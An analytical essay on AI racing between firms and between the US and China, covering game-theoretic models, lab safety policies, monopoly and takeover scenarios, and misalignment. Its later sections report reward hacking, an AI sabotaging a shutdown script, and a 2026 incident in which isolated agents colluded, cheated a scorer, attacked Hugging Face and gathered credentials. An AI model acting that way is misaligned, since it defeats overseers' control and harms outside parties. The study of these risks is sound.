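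Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. To take invented numbers, suppose the most powerful version of a weapon has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and states use a weaker version with a 5 percent chance instead. If research cuts the 30 percent to 15, they may decide that the powerful version is now worth using, raising the risk from 5 percent to 15. This can happen only if the states were holding back. If they were already using the most powerful version, making it safer lowers the risk.

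The race might also have no finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously, each earning more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, at least one firm would do better by not racing at full speed, and the leader stops to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

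Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds. Information helps here because the firms can react to each other. In a race where everyone chooses once, no one can react, and learning that a rival is close only adds to the temptation to take less care.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that no catastrophe is large enough to deter racing. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that a disaster hurts winner and loser alike. The harm from a disaster then appears in every player's payoff and doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting. This is convincing if the rival will go ahead regardless and is just as likely to cause the disaster. But if one side's restraint lowers the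 total risk, or makes the other side willing to slow down, the harm does affect the choice. Amodei's pacing proposal depends on that possibility, as does *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when states would choose to pause.

### How much speed comes from competition?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition adds to the risk of catastrophe. He models three companies as they advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research effort for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.

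Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he treats them as illustrations. The difference has two causes. Each company wants the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Even in Gan's lower case, a 25 percent risk, removing the contest for the prize before addressing the second cause closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. A company that slows down alone closes much less of that gap, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

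Delay helps in Gan's model because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay could even add to the danger by lengthening the time that people live with risky systems.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. It also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

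### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Most of these models leave out regulators, courts and wary customers. Drug companies compete hard to be first, yet they seldom cut safety to the minimum. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who reject unsafe drugs, injured patients who sue, and doctors who prefer medicines with a good record. AI developers face few approval requirements and unclear liability, and their customers find it hard to judge how safe a system is.

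*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds such a penalty to a race of many rounds. Two teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, but a careless team that is found out gets nothing. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60 percent of the market instead of 50, provided it isn't found out. If the chance of being found out is above one in six, its expected share falls below 50 percent and carelessness leaves it worse off, ignoring the money it saves on precautions. Even fairly modest enforcement can therefore matter when cutting corners brings only a small advantage.

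In September 2026 six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in his model it reduces some risks without slowing the race. A national regulator could bind every company in its country. But no regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so the original model may fit states better than companies.

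### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

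The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that attitudes to risk would explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful, but the evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the statistical analysis included.

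This pattern was found after the main predictions failed, so it needs a new test. The setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Still, if people respond more to a rival's carelessness than to the size of the danger, rumours that China is cutting corners could make American developers less careful, even if the rumours are false.

### What laboratories promise

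In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

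This resembles the position of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who cannot take more care than its lead allows without losing to a less careful rival. Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These would help if rivals made matching promises and could check that the others were keeping them.

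The change did loosen the policy, though only to a limited extent. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard and promised to match rivals' better safeguards where the cost is similar. But a demanding security standard against model theft became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which leaves the decision to the company when competition is fiercest.

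OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 more explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. If several companies had such clauses, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

### Shortened testing

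The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week before launch. Employees said the company had "failed" its first test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which cites the article, concludes that competition is driving AI companies into a race to the bottom. Several safety researchers left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 because, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, they feared that launch dates were taking precedence over safety.

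In a milder case, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval allows better tests but lets models change more between them.

These companies and their nearest rivals are all American. The cases are fairly good evidence that commercial deadlines shorten testing, but not that fear of China has done so. Still, a government in a hurry would have even more power than a company to overrule its testers.

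### Can safety be an advantage?

Safety can help to sell a product, although Armstrong and colleagues assume that it only slows a team down. A company won't pay for an AI agent that deletes its files, and an army has little use for a drone that ignores orders. Work that makes models follow instructions is partly safety research and partly product development, so a developer that neglected it might fall behind. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies' business strategies could lead customers to demand either more safety and security or less.

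Competition probably rewards safety that buyers can see. A customer notices within days if a model is unreliable, but may never learn whether it would deceive its developers if it were given more power, and has no reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Developers in a race will probably keep the precautions that earn back their cost, but they are tempted to drop slow tests for rare and hidden failures, which are the tests most likely to reveal that an AGI is misaligned.

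## How bad would it be if one rival alone had AGI?

Some American officials speak as if nothing could be worse than China winning the AI race. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if that happened (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He also said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The same month Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks voiced concern about China merely eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). President Trump said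 that "negative forces" were behind the warnings about AI itself and were "bringing up things that won't happen" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026).

Taken literally, Bessent's words describe an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster for everyone. But China could "win" by selling more AI abroad or by conquering the world, and conquest would do far more harm. The officials don't explain how selling more AI would lead to conquest, but Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei do.

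### From a lead to permanent rule

Aschenbrenner sets out the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI learns to do AI research, so the country with the best AI improves it fastest. A lead of a few months could then separate human-level systems from far superhuman ones.
2. The leader sets its AI to work on weapons. Billions of automated scientists and engineers squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade.
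3. The leader can now disarm any rival, including a nuclear one, and robot factories let it outproduce everyone else.
4. If the leader is a dictator, AI police and soldiers make his rule permanent, because they never disobey.

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American side was 20 to 30 years ahead. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

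In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. Ten million each could work on military strategy, intelligence, new weapons and drone production. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Much of this concerns superintelligence rather than AGI. A rival that alone had AGI would still have to develop superintelligence before anyone else caught up.

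### Does a lead grow?

METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research supports the first step. Faster progress also means that a lead of the same length produces a larger gap in capability. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a country six months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable.

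But the rival still reaches the same level of AI six months later, unless the leader stops it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore adds a step in which the leader uses its better AI to interfere with other countries' AI development. The leader then has time to build economic, industrial and finally military dominance. Without that step, it has only a few months to turn better software into power over another great state.

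A state can also lose its lead to spies. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were so badly guarded that Chinese spies could steal their algorithms, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He meant this as a reason to fear China, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone, including China, could keep a monopoly for long.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind the Americans by using smuggled chips, renting computing power in foreign data centres and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If China took the lead, American companies could presumably copy its work in some of the same ways, with far more chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

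But a country can distil only a model that it can use. The more dangerous leader would keep its best AI secret, guard the weights well and use the AI mainly for research. Rivals who copied its public products would always be copying older AI.

### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power?

A country far ahead in AI would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on others.

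Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove the check that nuclear deterrence provides. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage the enemy's nuclear weapons, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He intends his argument to cover superintelligence too. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker must destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of things have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Even an extremely clever AI would have no good way to estimate the odds of success.

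The defender can also keep making the problem harder, with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, America could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters can't go. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into the other country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he thinks mind control on that scale is unlikely.

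Even a nearly perfect first strike might not prevent retaliation. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of a strike that destroys 95 percent of an arsenal. The United States has roughly 1,700 deployed warheads, so about 85 would survive, and any leader in Beijing considering such a strike would have to expect to lose many Chinese cities.

The best reply to Fearon is that AI might make technology advance too fast for countries to protect their nuclear deterrents in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that these deterrents have survived because technology advanced slowly enough for countries to protect them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader in AI could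 then build what it needs for a disarming strike, while countries with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures.

This objection is serious, but the leader would need enormous amounts of new hardware, while some of the countermeasures are cheap and the submarines are already at sea. A rival with AGI therefore seems unlikely to conquer the United States or China unless progress is extremely fast and the victim fails to react. But countermeasures such as bombs hidden in foreign cities, or missiles that no one can recall after launch, would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might also attack the leader's AI project first.

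Countries without nuclear weapons have much less protection. Fearon expects AGI to help armies take their territory, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't regard as vital. It could, for example, help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. So a Chinese monopoly on AGI would probably threaten Taiwan, the Philippines or Vietnam long before it threatened the United States.

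### Factories and occupied countries

Better weapons designs are of little use until someone builds the weapons. As Fearon notes, a brilliant plan for drone swarms still needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions that people and departments will disagree about. The armed forces then have to learn to use the drones. In the same volume, Karl Mueller assumes that it would take more than a few years to spread AGI through a major economy and its military.

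Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building, and that the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year. An economy becomes almost 14 times as large in a decade at 30 percent growth a year, compared with 1.3 times at 3 percent. But the gap would grow that wide only if the country in second place went without AGI for the whole decade. Size can also achieve little against nuclear weapons. The United States can't safely invade North Korea, even though the American population is about 14 times as large and the American economy is vastly larger.

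Software can be deployed faster, and Anthropic expects that a government could start using a new AI capability for hacking or targeting within weeks. A surprise victory, if possible at all, would probably come through cyberattacks and existing weapons. But hacked systems can be repaired, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly with force.

These limits would constrain China less than the United States. China has a huge manufacturing base, and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. China lacks chips, so it would find it harder to gain a lead in AI, but it could more easily use that lead to build machines.

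Beating an army is also easier than ruling a country. The 1991 coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army but left Saddam Hussein in power. The Americans occupied Iraq in 2003 and faced years of insurgency despite their far superior technology. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between a superintelligent power and the conquistadors who overcame the Aztecs, but the conquistadors had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their enemies. A ruler who wanted to control foreign countries by technology alone would need AI that could police them.

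### Could the rule last forever?

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, desert or stage a coup, whereas automated police would not. Aschenbrenner also imagines AI that uses nearly perfect lie detection to check every citizen for signs of dissent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities.

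The danger that the Chinese government would use AGI to secure the party's rule at home is probably the most believable part of the argument, because the government already rules those people and other countries' nuclear weapons wouldn't stop it. For the same reasons, the danger doesn't depend on a monopoly. If Beijing got AGI a year after Washington, it could still do this, unless the United States overthrew the Chinese government or kept it from ever getting AGI. Winning the race might therefore protect Americans from Chinese rule but do little for people in China.

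A monopoly on AGI adds the danger that autocratic rule spreads, even without conquest. China already exports surveillance technology that helps other autocrats, and if it alone had AGI, governments that wanted its benefits might have to accept China's terms.

The claim that the rival's rule would last forever is a stronger one. The ruler would eventually die, or want to live on by some new means, and his successors could quarrel over who commands the AI. The AI would also have to keep obeying through every upgrade. If it didn't, the monopoly would end with nobody in control of the AGI.

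If one step in Aschenbrenner's argument is right, the others are more likely to be right too. An AI that could hide millions of drones from every sensor could probably also run the factories that make them and police the countries they conquer. People who expect such AI within months of AGI can reasonably believe the whole argument, but those who expect AI to stay near human level for several years have good reason to doubt every step except repression at home.

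### A Chinese-led world and an American-led one

If one country came to dominate, the harm would depend on how it used its power. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than AGI controlled by the US government, and they disagreed sharply.

One reader expected China to share the wealth from AGI more equally than the United States, because American wages have stagnated while the very rich have grown much richer. The Chinese Communist Party has a socialist doctrine, and poverty has fallen enormously under its rule. But a government whose machines do all the work has less reason to look after its people. Americans could vote out a government that neglected them, as long as elections still decided who governed, while the Chinese would have to rely on the party's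 goodwill.

The case against Beijing is much stronger on freedom. The Chinese government censors speech, locks up dissidents and has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale. Dictatorships have seldom relaxed their control just because they were secure, though a party that nobody could overthrow might feel safe enough to do so. Even then, the freedom to complain would be worth less because complaints couldn't change anything.

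Over the long run, a society's ability to discover its mistakes may matter most. If the great powers had frozen their morals in 1800, women would still have no vote and slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Aschenbrenner supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants people to be able to correct mistakes. Liberal countries are probably better at this because they allow more open argument. But China has changed too, moving from Mao's communes to a largely market economy in a few decades, and Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture, became a democracy. The obstacle to open argument in China therefore seems to be the party's institutions rather than its culture, and those institutions might change again if AGI didn't make them permanent first.

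The United States compares less favorably on conduct abroad. Since 1949 China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, but its last major war was in 1979. It has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has hundreds of overseas bases and has repeatedly fought far from home, sometimes to replace governments. A non-American commenter in the LessWrong discussion saw little sign that either government's current leaders would care about people elsewhere.

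But China may be restrained only because it lacks power, and it threatens to take Taiwan by force. The United States also had few overseas possessions in 1890, when its army was small, but by 1900 it had beaten Spain and was fighting to control the Philippines.

An American-led world therefore looks better for freedom and for moral change, and probably somewhat better for people who want to resist the leader's wishes. It is less clear that it would be richer for most people or more peaceful. Erich Grunewald, another contributor to the discussion, added that American courts, voters and a free press can expose reckless decisions that Chinese censors would hide. But if AGI weakened those institutions, most of the American advantage would disappear.

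### A handful of people

Seizing power today takes the help of many soldiers and officials, but a plotter would need almost nobody if AI did their work and obeyed the plotter. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy this way. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. A project's leader could, for instance, give its systems a secret loyalty that would remain after the government started using them.

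In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this danger to argue against racing. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then a race to build it also threatens liberal democracy at home, because whoever controlled a system that could defeat the Chinese army could presumably overpower Congress and the courts as well.

Amodei accepts much of this. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such AI, and notes that the East India Company once took on many of a state's powers. His remedies include banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and letting a court or legal panel switch off weapons that receive unlawful orders. Forethought wants outsiders to audit AI for hidden loyalties and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Decoder's *Anthropic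 CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that its products could strengthen autocracy at home.

Safeguards like these are easier to adopt in a country with independent courts and companies. But they take time, and a government that believes it is months from losing everything to China will be tempted to delay them.

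### Is one AGI power safer than two?

A monopoly might at least remove the pressure to hurry. Aschenbrenner thinks that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend some of that time on safety, for example by pausing for six months while researchers checked that they could control the next system. He expects no such pause if the lead is only two months. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wants to stay ahead both because authoritarian governments would use AI badly and because a close race is dangerous in itself.

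This reasoning doesn't require the leader to be a democracy. A large lead would give Chinese engineers just as much time. Beijing could also order its companies to stop competing with each other, which Washington would find harder. But China's shortage of chips makes a large Chinese lead unlikely, so if China led, an American company would probably be close behind.

A government without a rival would have more time, but it could still hurry because it wanted the profits, faced an election or had an ageing ruler who hoped for a cure. It might not know that it had a monopoly, since a competitor could be working in secret. And if its AGI began to escape control, no other country would have AGI to help contain it. When several states have AGI, each can test the others' claims and resist their mistakes, but each also adds another chance of an accident.

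States racing for a monopoly would also do most of their hurrying before any of them had it, so the winner could start being careful only after building its AGI in haste. A monopoly looks safest if the country that gets it is already far ahead without racing.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States is the only great power in modern times to have had a revolutionary weapon to itself. It destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945 and remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

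The United States did not try to conquer the world during its four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes this to ethical, political and normative reasons. In 1946 the United States even proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. Moscow refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs in the meantime. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans flew in food and coal rather than attack.

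But the United States couldn't easily have won such a war. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the following year a military committee concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe throughout the American monopoly. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a government that could win easily would act, and the United States had already used the bomb on Japan, which couldn't retaliate with one.

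The monopoly was also shorter than Washington expected. In 1949 American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given the Soviets details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the idea that a monopoly reduces haste. America worked slowly on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb while it had no nuclear rival. About five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead, although the government's main scientific advisers had recommended against a crash programme.

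In some ways, a monopoly on AGI would be more worrying than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in the 1940s. The bomb could destroy Moscow, but it couldn't help govern the city, find secret Soviet laboratories or design its own successor. AGI might help with all of these. Horror at the thought of killing millions of people also helped restrain the United States. It might do less to restrain a government that could use AGI to disable a rival's data centres without killing anyone.

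## How likely and how bad is AGI that nobody controls, and does it matter who builds it?

A government can use AGI to impose its will only if the AGI does what the government wants, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing goals into it, and then infer from its behaviour what it has learned.

### How training can produce goals nobody intended

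In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a system attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

The score used to train an AI is sometimes a poor measure of what its developers wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a boat-racing game in which an AI player learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. One agent, given the task of recreating a software package, exploited a flaw in the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Training reinforces behaviour that earns a high reward, so such cheating becomes more common.

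A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the player often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. Nobody could have told during training whether it was seeking the coin or the end of the level, because both goals led to the same place. An AGI with the wrong goal might behave well until its circumstances changed, for example when it could first act without supervision.

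### Why so many goals lead to power

Money, computing power and access to other systems help with most goals, and a switched-off system can't pursue any. Sam Altman, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought an AI probably wouldn't care much about humans either way, but might wipe them out while pursuing another goal, because the resources humans now use could help with most goals.

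Suppose an agent can bring about ten different outcomes, and nine of them require it to keep running. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a 90% chance that it has a reason to avoid being shut down. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. But developers don't pick goals at random, and a system whose only goal is to finish a report by noon gains nothing from conquering territory. The argument applies best to systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods, which companies and armies have strong reasons to build.

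Experiments that test whether models resist shutdown are hard to interpret. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. The model had probably been trying to finish its task, not to survive. That is reassuring about o3, but a much more capable system that put its task above human orders would be dangerous whatever its motive.

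### The argument that any builder's superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline:

1. Training gives an AI goals that are only loosely related to what its trainers wanted. Evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and humans invented contraception and artificial sweeteners.
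2. Very few of the goals an AI might end up with are best served by a world full of healthy, free people.
3. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. Nobody can predict which moves a strong chess program will play against an amateur, but everyone can predict the winner.
4. Engineers usually learn from failures. Here, the methods have to work the first time on a system that could overpower humanity, and developers can only have tested them on systems that couldn't.

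On this view, it makes no difference whether the builder is American or Chinese, or whether its intentions are good. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban.

The third step is convincing if superintelligence means intelligence far beyond that of humans, although the physical obstacles to quick conquest discussed above would also slow an AI acting for itself. The first and fourth steps are more doubtful. An AI whose goal differs slightly from the intended one might still leave people alive and reasonably free, and developers may be able to learn more about future systems from today's than the fourth step implies.

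### Reasons for lower estimates

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI that plans and acts on its own | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
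| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The first two steps now look close to certain, and setting both to 100 percent raises the product to about 10 percent. Someone who also put each of the last four steps at 95 percent would get 81 percent. Most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure.

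Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), argue that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution could shape human brains only indirectly, through genes, while developers can adjust every connection in an artificial network and choose all its training data. Language models also start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so they understand what people mean and what they value. A model can understand a value without having it, but that understanding makes the value easier to teach.

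People might also notice problems early. If capability rises gradually, weaker systems will misbehave first, and developers can use other AI systems to watch for misbehavior. The physical obstacles to a quick takeover would give people time to react.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a system clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to behave well until it could. This reply is strong if progress is sudden. It is weaker if many AI systems of similar ability are checking each other, unless those systems share the same flaw or help each other cheat. All these numbers are very uncertain. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out.

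### Many flawed systems or one that nobody can correct

The phrase "widespread misaligned AI" can mean two different dangers. Millions of systems might each cheat, cut corners or make bad decisions, and the damage could add up. Or one superintelligence, perhaps running in many copies, might become impossible for anyone to correct.

Forecasters disagree widely about the chances. In a May and June 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The experts and other forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses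 rapidly by 2030 and 2 percent if it progresses slowly.

People can usually switch off and repair flawed AI systems, as they do with faulty aircraft, but this might become harder if companies, armies and ministries came to depend on those systems. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which humans gradually lose control of many parts of society without any single system seizing power. That loss could be as permanent as one caused by a single system taking over.

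The claim that misaligned AGI threatens every state equally is nearly true of an uncontrollable superintelligence but often false of ordinary flawed systems. If badly aligned AI runs Chinese power stations, the blackouts will mostly be in China, and an American strategist might see that as an advantage. But a superintelligence could copy itself to foreign data centres and use resources wherever it found them. If it released a deadly virus, the virus would spread to countries whether or not they had joined the race.

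### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network.

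No human had asked the agents to do any of this. They believed an automatic scorer would check how they had found their answers, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on another motive, their search for solutions. The scorer didn't check how they had found their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Much of this fits the theory of unintended goals. OpenAI found that training had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected passwords and access that might help the group. One agent paused because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

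Other details fit less well. Some agents refused to take part, and some undid their colleagues' work to stop a transfer of private data. Several gave up their own chances of success, or ended their own runs, to get information for the rest. That would be surprising if they wanted above all to survive, though an agent that cared most about the group's project might do the same. Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of METR's report, writes in a summary of it that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

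OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the company's technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both describe behaviour that appeared well before the attack. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

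But OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses with its public products. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A laboratory that took these precautions could probably have prevented this incident, but the same precautions might not work against a system that understood them much better.

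METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long records to analyse and had to leave much of that work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and they didn't study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that.

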